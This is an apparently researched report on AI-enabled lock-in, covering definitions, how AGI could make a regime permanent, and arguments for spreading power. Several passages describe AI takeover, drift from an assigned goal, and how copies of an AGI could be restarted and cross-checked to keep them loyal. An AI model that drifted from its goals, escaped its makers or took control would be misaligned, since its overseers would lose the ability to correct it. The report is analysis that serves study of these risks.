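# Keeping options open and avoiding permanent lock-in as AI advances

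## What lock-in, open options and metastable states are

Lock-in is an event that greatly reduces uncertainty about an important long-run feature of the world by making most of the alternatives very unlikely. The feature might be who governs, which values powerful people hold, or whether there are any people at all. The idea comes from writing about humanity's long-term future. It bears on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does all tasks at least as well and as cheaply as a human, because AGI could let one set of rulers, institutions or values last indefinitely. Much of the debate is about how to keep other futures possible, and whether spreading power among many actors would help.

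Francisco Franco ruled Spain from 1939 until he died in November 1975. Spain held a free general election in June 1977 and had a democratic constitution by the end of 1978. In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025), the philosopher William MacAskill imagines that Stalin, in the 1950s, could have uploaded his mind to a computer or trained an AGI to imitate his personality very closely. He could then have filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. Unless outsiders interfered, such a regime could have gone on without end.

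Most dictatorships, unlike Spain's, survive the dictator's death. The political scientists Erica Frantz and Andrea Kendall-Taylor, in Good Authority's *What happens when ailing dictators die?*, looked at all 79 autocrats who died in office of natural causes between 1946 and 2012. In 87% of cases the regime, meaning the group in power and its rules for governing, was still in place a year later, and in 76% it was still in place after five years. When leaders left in other ways, such as coups, revolts or term limits, only 43% of regimes survived the first year. After a death in office, the elites who had backed the dictator mostly united behind a successor. So in the Stalin example, it perhaps matters less that the ruler never dies than that his generals are copies of himself, which leaves no elite that could desert him.

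### Three ways to define it

Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, defines lock-in as a drop in uncertainty about how some feature of the world will turn out in the long run. Before a certain time, the outcome is notably uncertain, and afterwards only a much smaller set of possibilities has any real probability. Suppose four constitutions each have a 25% chance of governing the world in the distant future, and after a war one of them has a 97% chance and the others 1% each. The war was a lock-in event, even though all four constitutions are still possible.

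Finnveden and colleagues' probabilities are the forecasts of an observer who has watched millions of civilisations like ours and knows far more than we do, but who still has to treat the weather or the DNA of future children as random. A person with ordinary knowledge can then say that an institution is "50% likely to be very stable", meaning there is an even chance that this observer would think it very likely to last. Their examples of lock-in include human extinction and a wave of independent space colonies so scattered that nobody could ever coordinate them again, which would make disunity permanent.

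They worry most about global value lock-in. Powerful actors might once have come to hold many different values, but after lock-in they all hold values from a much smaller set and are unlikely to adopt any from outside it. They count this as lock-in if it lasts at least millions of years and makes a substantial difference to how good the future is, so it need not be permanent.

An older definition is based on what people are able to do. In *The precipice*, Toby Ord (2020) treats a civilisation as locked in when key aspects of its future are "almost impossible to change". He is concerned with existential catastrophe, which he describes as "getting locked into a bad set of futures": a world without humans, a world without civilisation, or a civilisation stuck in a terrible form.

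The two definitions differ on societies whose rulers could change things but won't. Suppose a council of nine people who do not age commands every army on Earth through obedient AI systems. They could rewrite the constitution tomorrow, but they like it as it is and have made sure they always will. On Ord's wording, whether this society is locked in depends on whose options are considered, since the council can change the constitution and its subjects cannot. Finnveden and colleagues avoided his definition because it requires deciding which beings have which options, which is hard to settle for beings designed to dislike certain changes. On their own definition the society is clearly locked in, because the informed observer would expect the constitution to survive.

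They admit that their definition has a weakness. A society that has argued about its values for a thousand years might still listen to a new argument, but be very unlikely to hear one that changes its mind. Uncertainty would be as low there as under the council. The definition therefore doesn't distinguish this society from one that hastily froze its first guess, though most people would rather live in the society that had debated its values.

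MacAskill thinks the definition by Finnveden and colleagues is the best available, but he still finds "lock-in" an awkward term. It suggests a trap with no exit, which leaves out the contented rulers, a case he considers central. Defining lock-in as a state that persists doesn't work well either. A society might be locked into an endless cycle of boom and bust even though its state keeps changing. Similarly, the United States or China might come to dominate the world after someone builds superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human. The dominant country's government might change beyond recognition over the following centuries, but which country it had been could still matter enormously and permanently.

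He therefore prefers the term "persistent path-dependence", by which he means effects that could easily have gone otherwise, that last for a large part of civilisation's lifetime, and that change how good we should expect the future to be. Lock-in is then a large and predictable case of persistent path-dependence. It has no sharp threshold, because nobody has said how much uncertainty is "notable" or how big a reduction is "significant". This is a real problem for anyone who hopes to write a law or treaty against lock-in, but it is probably unavoidable.

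### Open options

Optionality is the range of substantially different futures that people can still reach and choose between. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), MacAskill lists it among the conditions that would help a society steer itself well, and compares humanity to a teenager who doesn't know what to do in life but knows that a good education will keep options open.

Lock-in concerns how predictable the future is, and optionality concerns whether anyone gets to choose it. They are nearly opposites, but a future can be unpredictable without being open to choice. Two states drifting into a war that neither wants, for example, face a very uncertain future and have little say in it. A future can also be predictable when people have many options. The members of the council of nine could choose almost anything, yet an observer can predict what they will choose. A policy that keeps the future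 unpredictable therefore doesn't keep options open unless it also preserves people's ability to choose among them.

It also matters whose options are at stake. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) uses "optionality" to mean the choices open to democratic governments, and proposes widening them by giving regulators better information and more flexible legal powers. But a government with many options might use them to restrict everyone else's.

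### How many powers, and how different

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "singleton" for the extreme case of concentrated power. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its supremacy, and it has effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxes and territory. A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, or a superintelligent machine that enforced a few background rules and was otherwise almost invisible. An ordinary world government would not be a singleton if independent space colonies lay within reach of Earth.

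"Unipolar" and "multipolar" are less precise terms. A unipolar world has one dominant power, though many other states may still exist. A multipolar world has several powers, none of which can overrule the rest. Consolidation is movement from a multipolar world towards a unipolar one, as control over AI and the power it brings pass to fewer actors.

A decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for its holder to dominate all rivals, might lead to a singleton, a world order with a single highest authority. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) requires that the leader be able to neutralise any adversary quickly, with little or no loss to itself, and afterwards maintain an order that nobody can challenge. Scholars of international relations call the present system anarchy because no authority stands above states, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*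 (2026) argues that a state with such an advantage could replace anarchy with hierarchy. But the advantage is only a capability, and a country might hold it for a time without establishing a singleton.

All of these terms refer to the number of actors, not how much the actors differ. People often confuse the two, as if a world with many powers must also have many values.

| | Powerful actors share one set of values | Powerful actors differ in their values |
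|---|---|---|
| **One agency at the top** | A dictatorship staffed by copies of its ruler | A world republic with many ways of life inside it |
| **Several powers** | Independent states that have all adopted one creed | Rival states with different ideologies |

Bostrom wrote that a singleton could contain an enormous variety of agents pursuing their own goals, as a liberal democracy does. He also wrote that if all advanced cultures came to accept the same fundamental values, he would call them a singleton "in the broad sense". That sense is too broad for this report, because a state that shares its values with others but answers to no common authority can still change its mind and abandon them. Under a single agency, different ways of life last only as long as the agency tolerates them.

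As Finnveden and colleagues define it, global value lock-in depends only on the columns of this table, not on the number of powerful actors.

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) treats lock-in as the irreversible entrenchment of a belief. It uses a small mathematical model to simulate people and AI systems who learn about an unknown quantity partly from one another. The outcome depends on whether (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ exceeds 1, where N is the number of agents and the two lambdas measure how much humans trust AI and AI trusts humans. The group's belief moved towards the truth when the expression was 0.9, but all 15 simulated runs settled on a false value when it was 1.1. If both lambdas are 0.1, the expression reaches 1 at 101 agents, so for a fixed level of trust, a larger group is more likely to settle on a false belief. Real disagreements about values are much messier than simulated agents estimating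 a single number, but the model does show that adding participants who defer to each other adds no independent judgement.

A defender of pluralism should therefore want distributed variance, meaning real differences in values, methods and institutions among actors who each hold some power. Lock-in could still happen under strong defence-dominance, where holding territory or resources is much easier than taking them. Very different powers might then keep their territory for ever, each with values that never change.

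### Valleys and hazard rates

Society is like a ball on hilly ground. The ball is unstable on a hilltop, where the lightest touch sends it rolling. It is stable at the bottom of a deep valley, where no likely push will get it out. It is metastable in a shallow valley partway down a slope, where small knocks don't dislodge it but a hard enough shove carries it over the rim. A metastable political order likewise resists small shocks and lasts a long time, but people can still leave it.

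*Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* describes a world in which AI is rapidly shifting the balance of power between nations as unstable, like a ball on a hilltop. It argues that such a period cannot last long, because if several groups held a decisive strategic advantage one after another, at least one would probably use it to entrench itself. If that is right, the practical question is which stable state the world settles into and how hard that state would be to leave.

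The depth of a metastable state can be roughly measured by its hazard rate, the chance per year that it ends, given that it has lasted so far. In Frantz and Kendall-Taylor's figures, the hazard for an autocratic regime is 13% in the first year after its ruler's death and works out at about 3% a year over the next four. A regime with a steady hazard of 3% lasts about thirty years on average. An order with a hazard of one in a thousand has an even chance of lasting about 700 years, which is roughly as long as one might want a metastable state to last. To have an even chance of lasting a million years, an order would need a hazard below one in a million every year. No government has come close to that, and whether AGI could make one that stable is a technical question about copying, storage and the control of AI systems.

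The hazard does not have to start low, because rulers can use each period of entrenched power to secure a longer one. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

Finnveden and colleagues point out that a society with a fixed chance each year of falling into a permanent state will almost certainly fall into one eventually. At 1% a year, the chance of staying out for five centuries is less than 1%. To keep its options open for very long, a society would have to push that yearly chance towards zero and keep it there, which is already a kind of stabilisation.

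### Good lock-in

Lock-in can be good. A permanent ban on slavery would be a lock-in, but it would close off only futures in which some people have no choices at all. Finnveden and colleagues give basic human rights as their example of something worth making permanent, and they suggest that the best institutions might be stable against everything except a few approved sources of change, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. Some stability of this sort may be necessary to prevent bad values from being locked in later.

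People tend to think their own values are among those that should be made permanent. In *Viatopia*, MacAskill notes that every generation has had people who were sure they knew what a perfect society looked like, and that their descendants found the errors obvious. A slaveholding society that could make its laws permanent might well have made slavery permanent. A liberal may think it reckless not to lock out fascism, but a fascist can use the same reasoning against liberalism. The case for permanence is strongest for rules that protect people's ability to object and change course, and it weakens the more a rule prescribes how people should live.

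There are four main views on what to do. One is to spread power among many actors, since a society that goes wrong is easier to put right when other societies can compete with it, take in its emigrants and show its people something better. Another is to assume that a single power will probably dominate, and to try to make it a decent one. MacAskill and others favour a viatopia, a temporary order that is on track for a near-best future but has not chosen its final form. Winter and Bullock want governments to spend heavily now on the capacity to regulate AI, but not to commit to strict rules until they are clearly needed.

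## How AI could make a social order permanent

All four views take seriously the idea that somebody could build a social order with almost no chance of ever ending. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in*, by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, gives the fullest argument that this is possible. It argues that once AGI exists, people could preserve detailed values without loss and build institutions out of AI systems that faithfully pursue them. If most of the world's economic and military powers backed such an institution, it could last for at least millions of years. The argument requires only roughly human-level AI, although the right kind might take a while to develop after the first AGI. The paper focuses much more on whether such an order is feasible than on how likely it is.

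MacAskill illustrates the idea with a dominant power that wants to enforce a constitution for ever. It trains an AGI to understand the constitution and aim to enforce it, and puts every military and police robot under the AGI's control. It stores copies of the AGI in many places. From time to time it runs an original copy to check that the working systems haven't strayed from their goal, as if the US Supreme Court could ask Madison and Hamilton what they meant.

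### Storing values without loss

A written constitution records only a little of what its writers thought. Finnveden and colleagues point out that nobody can work out what the Bible's writers would have said about a moral dilemma that a new technology creates, because they didn't write down enough. A stored mind would hold far more than a text. If whole-brain emulation (running a copy of a human brain on a computer) becomes possible, later generations could ask emulations of the founders. If it doesn't, the founders could discuss hard cases at length with an AGI, which could then interpret each clause as they intended. The values preserved this way could be almost anything, such as democratic decision-making, a ban on certain weapons, or reverence for a particular religion.

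A computer stores any set of values as a long string of bits, and bits get damaged. The simplest protection is to keep several copies and take the majority version of each bit. Suppose each copy of a bit has an independent 1% chance of being wrong. With three copies, the majority is wrong only if at least two copies are, which has a probability of 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.03%. With five copies, at least three must be wrong, and the probability falls to about 0.001%.

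These figures assume that the errors are independent. If a tenth of them instead had a common cause that corrupted every copy at once, such as a design fault, the majority would be wrong at least 0.1% of the time, however many copies there were.

| Copies | Chance of a wrong majority if errors are independent | Chance if a tenth of errors hit every copy at once |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 3 | 0.03% | 0.12% |
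| 5 | 0.001% | 0.10% |

It is fair to assume that random hardware damage affects each copy independently, and redundancy protects against it extremely well. Suppose each bit has a 1.5 in 100 billion chance of flipping on any given day, and a machine compares the copies daily and repairs any that disagree. Over a billion years, three copies of a petabyte (a million gigabytes) would pick up about two million errors. Five copies would have a 99.99% chance of having no errors.

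Better error-correcting codes can protect data as well as plain copying does while using less storage. Computers can protect calculations too, by running each part on several pieces of hardware and passing on the most common answer. A calculation with *w* operations then takes roughly *w* log *w* operations, which is practical even when *w* is huge.

A meteor that hits a data centre damages all its bits together, so error-correcting codes inside the building won't help. If copies of the data are kept far apart, only a worldwide catastrophe or a deliberate attack could erase the values they store.

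### Keeping AI systems loyal to them

Even a perfectly preserved constitution won't help much if the AI systems that enforce it have other goals. Nobody has yet solved the alignment problem of making advanced AI systems reliably pursue the goals their developers intend. Finnveden and colleagues suspect that enough time and effort would solve it. Developers could test an AI system in many simulated emergencies, and might learn to read its thoughts directly. They could also build it without the desires for survival, status or sex that compete with a human official's duties.

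The AGI's values needn't match the founders' exactly. Each human successor in a long line would pass on the founders' values imperfectly, so founders might prefer an AGI that shared most of those values and never had to hand over power. If alignment fails altogether, Finnveden and colleagues think misaligned AI systems would probably end up in charge.

An aligned system might still drift. Error correction ensures that a computer stores its data and runs its program correctly, but a system can process new information correctly and end up with different goals. An AGI that enforces a constitution has to keep learning about the world. Human values seem to be spread across habits, intuitions and ways of thinking that experience keeps altering. An AGI's might be too, in which case its developers couldn't protect its goals by putting them in a separate file that learning never changed. Goals also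 depend on concepts, whose meanings can shift.

Suppose a constitution gives every adult one vote, and two centuries later a man makes 10,000 digital copies of himself. The AI officials have worked alongside such copies for decades and have come to treat each one as an adult. The officials may have drifted, or they may be sensibly applying an old rule to a new case.

Under the scheme in *AGI and Lock-in*, the institution would start up the original AGI, without those decades of experience, and tell it only what it needs to know to decide. Because the way the facts are presented might sway the answer, the institution would start many copies and give each one the evidence and arguments in a different order. Rulings that depended on the order would be a warning sign. Less-informed copies would also question better-informed ones to check whether their reasoning broke a rule that the originals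 never wanted broken. For routine work, the institution would often reset its AI systems to a thoroughly tested state. Other systems would supervise those whose jobs needed a long memory.

The assumption that errors are independent is much weaker here than it was for hardware, because identical copies tend to make identical mistakes. If a clever argument persuades one copy to abandon the constitution, it will probably persuade the others too, and a hundred votes will be little more reliable than one. Varying the briefings helps with mistakes that depend on order or emphasis, but not with a flaw that all the copies share.

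Finnveden and colleagues claim only that voting can remove drift that is effectively random. They suggest that the institution avoid arguments that mislead every copy. It could settle for an imperfect but safe answer and use simple AI filters to keep such arguments away from its other systems. In the extreme, it could forbid philosophy, or halt technological and social change so that nothing new needed interpreting.

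A society willing to stagnate has little need to learn, so it has little opportunity to drift. This is why they are especially confident that an order could last for millions of years on Earth. Such a society would be grim, and it might never leave Earth, where complex life is likely to die out within one or two billion years as the sun changes.

They add that resetting and testing minds in this way would be seriously wrong if the minds were human, and perhaps also if they were artificial. That concern might restrain a conscientious founder but not a ruthless one.

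### What has brought governments down

No past government has lasted anything like a million years, which is the obvious evidence against the claim that AI could make a social order permanent. Finnveden and colleagues reply that governments have fallen for reasons that may not apply in the future.

One reason past social orders have not lasted is foreign intervention. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" ended after 12 years, and the Aztec empire lasted about a century before Spanish conquistadors and their native allies invaded. Outsiders can also unsettle a country without invading it. The economist Bryan Caplan argues that Communist Party members in the Soviet Union lost faith in their system partly because people elsewhere were visibly richer and happier. Japan almost completely suppressed guns while it was isolated, and took them up again after an American fleet arrived in 1853. A world government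 would have no outsiders to invade or unsettle it. Several separate powers might have similar protection if defence became much easier than attack, or if AI enforced treaties between them.

Rulers also age and die. Caplan considers succession by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. But an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg suggests that the average dictator would have stayed in power only four years longer without ageing. Both could be right, because most dictators lose power in some other way before old age would remove them. Frantz and Kendall-Taylor's finding that most regimes survive a ruler's natural death also suggests that ageing rarely ends a regime. Ending ageing would therefore matter most for a regime that had already dealt with its other dangers.

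New technology has often changed which values do well. Farming brought people together in larger groups and favoured hierarchy, and the printing press helped Protestantism spread. Changes of this kind would stop at technological maturity, the point at which people have invented every major technology. They might stop mattering sooner if one coalition dominated the world and could make as many loyal AI systems as it liked. A new invention would then be unlikely to help a powerless group with different values overthrow the coalition.

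A lenient social order is harder to make permanent than a harsh one. Suppose a regime wants to keep power, do what its people want, and leave their beliefs alone. If a new technology leads the people to want a different regime, the current one must give up one of these aims.

The last cause is rebellion. Coups usually need soldiers and police to take part or stand aside, and a regime could replace them with AI systems that would do neither. Rebels would then have to defeat all the regime's forces, and surveillance could stop the rebels from ever becoming strong enough.

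Finnveden and colleagues estimate the cost of extreme surveillance, in which an AI watches each person on Earth full-time. In 2022, renting eight advanced AI chips, which together probably matched or exceeded the computing power of a human brain, cost about $10 an hour. At that price, the surveillance would have cost about $88,000 per person a year, for a total of about seven times the world's economic output. But the price of computing has historically fallen by a factor of 6 to 300 each decade, so ten years of similar declines would reduce the annual cost to between $300 and $15,000 per person.

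The regime probably wouldn't need to go that far. It would mainly have to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction or a rival army, and from settling parts of space beyond its control. The main uncertainty is cybersecurity, since a single hack might bring down a highly centralised world, whereas a decentralised one would survive it.

Natural disasters could still end such an order. Finnveden and colleagues cite Ord's estimate that natural risks have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing an existential catastrophe this century. That is about one in a million a year, which is close to the rate at which an order would have an even chance of lasting a million years. A civilisation of AI systems should be safer, because it couldn't catch diseases and could run on nuclear power while dust from an asteroid impact or a supervolcano blocked the sun. Alien civilisations could be strong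 enough to upset any order on Earth, but we probably won't meet one for billions of years.

### How confident they are

Finnveden and colleagues think they have a solid case that institutions could preserve information about values and that a dominant institution could prevent disruption. They are less certain about alignment and drift. They know of no credible objection to total stability, but say they can't identify and rule out every possible source of drift. Still, they think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate any internal drift it wanted to.

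Leaving aliens aside, they also think it more likely than not that a society could be stable for a trillion years. They consider their arguments fairly robust support for a probability of at least 20%.

These ratings are not independent. The argument about disruption assumes an institution that already dominates the world and has any number of loyal AI systems. If those systems drift, the police may desert after all. The solid argument about disruption therefore depends on the less certain claim that AI systems can stay loyal.

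### Immortal rulers and designed subjects

MacAskill describes several other ways people could gain more control over the future, including immortality. Digital minds needn't age, and AGI might lead to medicine that stops biological ageing too. The people who hold power when AGI arrives could then still hold it in the distant future. They would also have a stronger motive to entrench themselves, because they would live to enjoy the results. Even a ruler with no ideology would have a selfish reason to care about the next thousand years.

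The design of new beings could also make a social order permanent. Most future beings will probably be AI systems whose preferences somebody chooses, and parents may be able to choose their children's preferences too. MacAskill thinks the subjects of a dictatorship after AGI would more likely support it sincerely than secretly hate it, because the regime would have designed them to support it. If the ruler were certain that nobody would ever rebel, there would be no need for surveillance. People tend to picture a dictatorship more like the one in *The Handmaid's Tale*, where many of the subjects secretly hate the regime.

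A social order could become permanent without a dictator or any coercion. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science advances as older scientists die and younger ones replace them, and moral progress may work the same way. If each generation in a free country designed its children to share its morals, moral progress could stop.

People may also become able to edit their own beliefs and preferences. A religious zealot could make himself incapable of doubt, and a party loyalist could make her loyalty irrevocable. Moderate people might face social pressure to make themselves permanently horrified by opinions their community finds repugnant. Some edits would remove any wish to reverse them. For example, a person could choose to want to obey a certain teacher and to want to keep that desire. This matters most for the long-term future if the people who do it also hold power for a very long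 time.

Taking all such mechanisms together, MacAskill estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century. Variance measures how widely the possible outcomes are spread. Suppose the future will be either excellent or worthless, and that the odds today are even. The variance would fall by a third if, by 2100, the odds had moved to about 79 to 21 in either direction. He attributes most of the reduction to causes other than human extinction or AI takeover. The figure is his personal judgement and doesn't come from a model, so it is best read as a claim that the effect is large.

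### Lock-in escape velocity

Rulers wouldn't need all this technology at the start. In MacAskill's example of lock-in escape velocity, the leaders of a world government can count on only 10 years in power at first, but they use those years to secure another 20, then use those 20 to secure another 40. *Bootstrapping to viatopia* (MacAskill, 2025) points out that entrenchment can also deepen. A group might at first secure only its hold on office and later fix particular laws or values, without anyone having planned it from the start.

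Whether the rulers can keep power forever depends on how quickly their risk of losing it falls. Suppose each term is longer than the last, but the risk starts at 10% in the first term and halves every term after that. The probability that they never lose power is then 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.975 × …, which settles at about 81%. If the risk instead stays at 10% a term, they are certain to lose power eventually, because 0.9 multiplied by itself repeatedly approaches zero.

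| Terms completed | Years in power | Chance of surviving if the risk halves each term | Chance if the risk stays at 10% a term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 90% | 90% |
| 3 | 70 | 83% | 73% |
| 7 | 1,270 | 81% | 48% |
| 17 | 1.3 million | 81% | 17% |
| No limit | For ever | 81% | 0% |

Even in the last column, the rulers have about a one in six chance of lasting more than a million years, because each term is twice as long as the one before. If every term lasted 10 years, a steady 10% risk per term would give them about a 0.5% chance of lasting 500 years. So a regime can be very dangerous without ever reaching escape velocity, if it keeps lengthening the period over which it is secure.

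When the risk halves each term, the regime has a 19% chance of ever falling, and about 17 percentage points of that come in the first 70 years. The point of no return could therefore come long before anyone has the technology for a permanent order, and MacAskill thinks a society may already be able to reach escape velocity. He suggests that the American founders might turn out to have done so. Their liberal values have survived in recognisable form for over 250 years, and they might survive far longer if the United States built superintelligence first and founded AGI-enforced institutions on them.

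Leaders might begin to lock in a social order for ordinary reasons. AGI could speed up both technological change and the social processes that lead to wars, so one human lifetime could contain far more upheaval than it does now. Finnveden and colleagues argue that leaders who only wanted to stay safe and in office until they died might therefore have to make society much more stable than it would otherwise be. Once they had built the necessary institutions, they might be able to make society far more stable still with little extra effort.

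The example assumes that the risk would keep halving, which may not be true. Rulers learn from experience, but old regimes also accumulate problems that could outweigh what the rulers learn.

### Karnofsky's doubts about competition

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argued in a series of essays that AI could make this the most important century in history. In *Weak point in "most important century"* (Karnofsky, 2021), he named lock-in as one of the two weakest points in the series. He called his own discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy" and noted that no in-depth technical report supported it. *AGI and Lock-in* partly filled that gap two years later.

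Karnofsky thinks technology could plausibly remove most of the things that have kept societies changing, including death, the turnover of generations and rulers' inability to see everything that happens. He is much less sure that it would end competition between societies. Outsiders can attack even a government that has complete control of its own people, and more advanced technology doesn't obviously change that. But competition might end if one power got far enough ahead, if the main powers agreed to divide up the galaxy, or if space settlements proved much easier to defend than to attack.

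However, continued competition wouldn't necessarily keep the future open. If it went on without limit, the most ambitious, hard-working and aggressive beings might end up populating most of the galaxy and do little except strive for resources. This outcome would be predictable even though nobody chose it. Karnofsky suggests that keeping the future open might require deliberate measures to prevent both lock-in by governments and a predictable victory for the most competitive beings.

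Like Finnveden and colleagues, he expects time to favour lock-in, since even a few years under a government that wanted it might be enough.

### Hanson's objections

In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), a review of MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, the economist Robin Hanson objects that immortality doesn't give anyone stable values or control of the world. Until recently, biologists thought individual bacteria were immortal, yet bacteria compete fiercely and none has taken over. Firms, cities and nations can outlive all their members, but their values often change greatly.

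Hanson therefore thinks a takeover would need a power that kept its values stable and conquered everyone else. He thinks only one scenario comes close, in which a single AI system rapidly improves itself until it is stronger than all of humanity, and he doubts this will happen. He adds that any power that dominated Earth would face competition from aliens in roughly a billion years, so its rule wouldn't last forever.

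The point about aliens is probably correct but matters little, since a billion years of bad government is long enough to worry about. He is also right that immortality isn't sufficient. But *AGI and Lock-in*, which came out the year after his review, relies mainly on restarting and testing original copies. A city can't restart its founders, so how cities change is only weak evidence about an institution that could. His doubt that anyone could win such complete dominance is harder to answer, but whether a dominant power could keep its values is a separate question.

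Hanson also guesses that values would converge much faster under a central authority strong enough to limit competition than under competition itself. If he is right, a body set up to prevent lock-in could end up causing it.

Hanson has another objection that applies more directly to AI systems. In *Why Does Software Rot?*, he hypothesizes that systems which adapt to one context tend to become more fragile and harder to adapt to another. He thinks this is true of software, brains and biological species, among other things. The computer scientist Daniel Lemire offered Linux as a counterexample. Linus Torvalds wrote it for a particular kind of personal computer, and after decades of changes it now runs much of the internet and underlies Android phones. Hanson replied that such systems last because their core architecture stays the same and suits a stable problem. When a new environment needs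 a different architecture, people mostly have to start again.

An institution built on AGI could partly fix this by resetting degraded systems to their original state. But that original state might be suited to a world that no longer exists. An AGI that learned what "freedom of the press" meant in the 2030s might judge it poorly in the year 5000, however faithfully engineers had preserved the AGI.

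The institution could redesign the AGI and risk changing its values, or it could stop the world from changing. Only a power with no rivals could prevent change without falling behind. Hanson's objection is therefore strong against a stable order that still has rivals, but much weaker against one that has defeated them.

### Whether learning systems always drift

*Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) tested whether present-day AI agents drift from an assigned goal, in this case maximising profits for a fictional hedge fund in a stock-trading simulation. Recent agents mostly kept to the goal, even under pressure to abandon it. But when they were given a record in which weaker agents had already drifted, they often adopted the drift and failed to correct it.

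This is mixed evidence for anyone hoping to build a permanent order. Resistance to direct pressure seems to have improved, and restarting an original copy would wipe out any record it had inherited. But the restarted copy would need a briefing, and if systems that have drifted write it, they may pass their drift on to the copy that is supposed to detect it. The institution could get briefings from several independent sources, although after a few centuries it might struggle to find any that were still independent. The experiment used language models not designed for long-term stability, so it shows one way the scheme could fail, but not how often it would.

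A more general objection is that learning systems will inevitably drift. Error correction works on stored data because each copy can be compared with an original, but there is no original for the right response to a situation that nobody foresaw. Any system that monitors an AGI must also rely on a simplified picture of the world, so it will miss some changes, and small ones could build up over a long time.

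This is a good argument against perfect stability, but lock-in doesn't require perfect stability. Values could drift forever within a narrow range and still count as locked in. Even if drift had a 1 in 10,000 chance of ending the order each year, the order would last 10,000 years on average, about twice as long as writing has existed.

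## The case for spreading power among many actors

Nearly every route to a permanent order described so far requires a power with no serious rivals, so an obvious precaution is to prevent anyone from becoming that powerful. *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, an essay from the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that funds research on decentralised AI, argues that people have neglected this option. In most forecasts where AGI arrives soon, one authority controls it, either because a government takes over the leading companies or because a single AI system escapes its makers and takes charge. Many people assume that such a world would be safer. The essay lists the dangers they overlook, but concludes only that a world of many powers might be the lesser evil and deserves more study.

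Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argues for a more definite version of this view in *My techno-optimism* (2023). The AI researcher Beren Millidge thinks it somewhat more likely that many AI systems will share power than that one will dominate, mainly because he doubts that one could improve itself fast enough to leave close rivals behind. He sees both advantages and dangers in shared power. Together, these writers make four arguments, which people often conflate even though they rest on different assumptions.

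### Rivals can expose and resist a bad regime

It is hard to tell how badly a government is doing without another one to compare it with. If a world government banned a new class of medicines and announced that the ban had saved millions of lives, nobody could easily check. If there were instead a neighbouring country that allowed the medicines, and its people lived five years longer, the announcement wouldn't convince anyone for long. Caplan thought something like this happened to the Soviet Communist Party, whose members could see that foreigners were better off.

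Central authorities make mistakes even when they mean well. In his essay *d/acc* (2025), Buterin complains that the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that Covid spreads through the air. Scientists elsewhere could keep saying that it did because the WHO had no power to stop them. A world authority with the power to silence them might have taken much longer to correct itself.

*Multipolar AI is Underrated* adds that if one organisation held ultimate power, ambitious people would compete fiercely to run it, and that such competition favours the ruthless. A ruthless person can also come to lead one of several states, but would still have to deal with the others.

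AI developers can check one another too. When a company releases a model, the public often finds faults that the company's own testers missed. According to the essay, a single organisation would probably spend less on looking for faults than a whole industry would. A reader commenting on the essay suggests that two AI systems asked to debate a question are less likely to collude if their designs are unrelated. The reader adds that people too weak to defeat either of two superintelligent systems might still be able to decide which one wins a conflict between them. That would be precarious, but it would give them more influence than they would have over a single system.

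Exposure to a better society often does little by itself to weaken a bad regime. North Korea has had a far richer and freer neighbour for decades, and the Kim family still rules it. A regime with AI police, or with subjects designed to admire it, would have even less to fear from such a neighbour. This argument therefore depends mostly on rivals being strong enough to resist a bad regime, or willing to take in the people who leave it.

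### Room to fail and try again

Millidge mainly argues that people almost never solve a hard problem on the first try. If the first AGI takes over the world and has the wrong goals, nobody can correct them. If it is instead one of many systems with roughly equal power, its makers can learn from what went wrong, and a better system will probably replace it fairly soon.

His example is GPT-4, the language model OpenAI released in 2023. Almost nobody in 2015 foresaw that advanced AI would look like this. He thinks that if alignment researchers at that time had needed to make GPT-4 safe without seeing it or its predecessors, they would almost certainly have failed. But after a few years of trial and error on earlier systems, developers had methods that worked reasonably well.

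Being able to try again after a failure can greatly reduce the risk of disaster. Suppose each attempt to build a trustworthy AGI has a 50% chance of success, and one failure in ten is beyond repair. If the first attempt decides everything, the risk of disaster is 50%. If people can repair the other failures and keep trying, each attempt has a 50% chance of success and a 5% chance of disaster. The overall risk of disaster before success is then 5/55, or about 9%.

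However, in a world of many powers, other companies and states go on building new systems after the first success, and each of those could also go disastrously wrong. If every system has a 5% chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster among twenty systems is about 64%. Repeated attempts therefore reduce the total risk only if developers learn quickly enough to make later systems much safer. Engineers have learned a great deal from air crashes, but they could do so because each crash left everyone else alive and the industry running.

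Learning would also be slower for political values than for software, because the faults of a constitution may take generations to show, while a faulty AI system may misbehave within a week. And developers might learn the wrong lesson if competition rewards something other than good values, a worry Millidge discusses in *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* (2026).

### Trade and argument between different values

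When two groups with different values each hold some power, they can often make a deal that suits both. One community might care most about preserving the Earth's wilderness, while another wants room for as many happy digital minds as possible. If the second community leaves the wilderness alone in return for a larger share of the lifeless planets, each gets most of what it wants. If either community ruled alone, the other would have to depend on its generosity.

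Most possible deals never happen, because the parties have to find each other, agree on terms and make sure that nobody cheats. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* suggests that personal AI systems could make this much easier. A person's AI could search constantly for suitable partners and negotiate with their AI systems. It might also help prevent cheating, which is the hardest of these problems. Two people who would both keep a bargain may still refuse it because neither can be sure of the other. The AI researcher Andrew Critch and others have studied programs that can read each other's source code. A program that can check how its counterpart will respond avoids this uncertainty, so it can agree.

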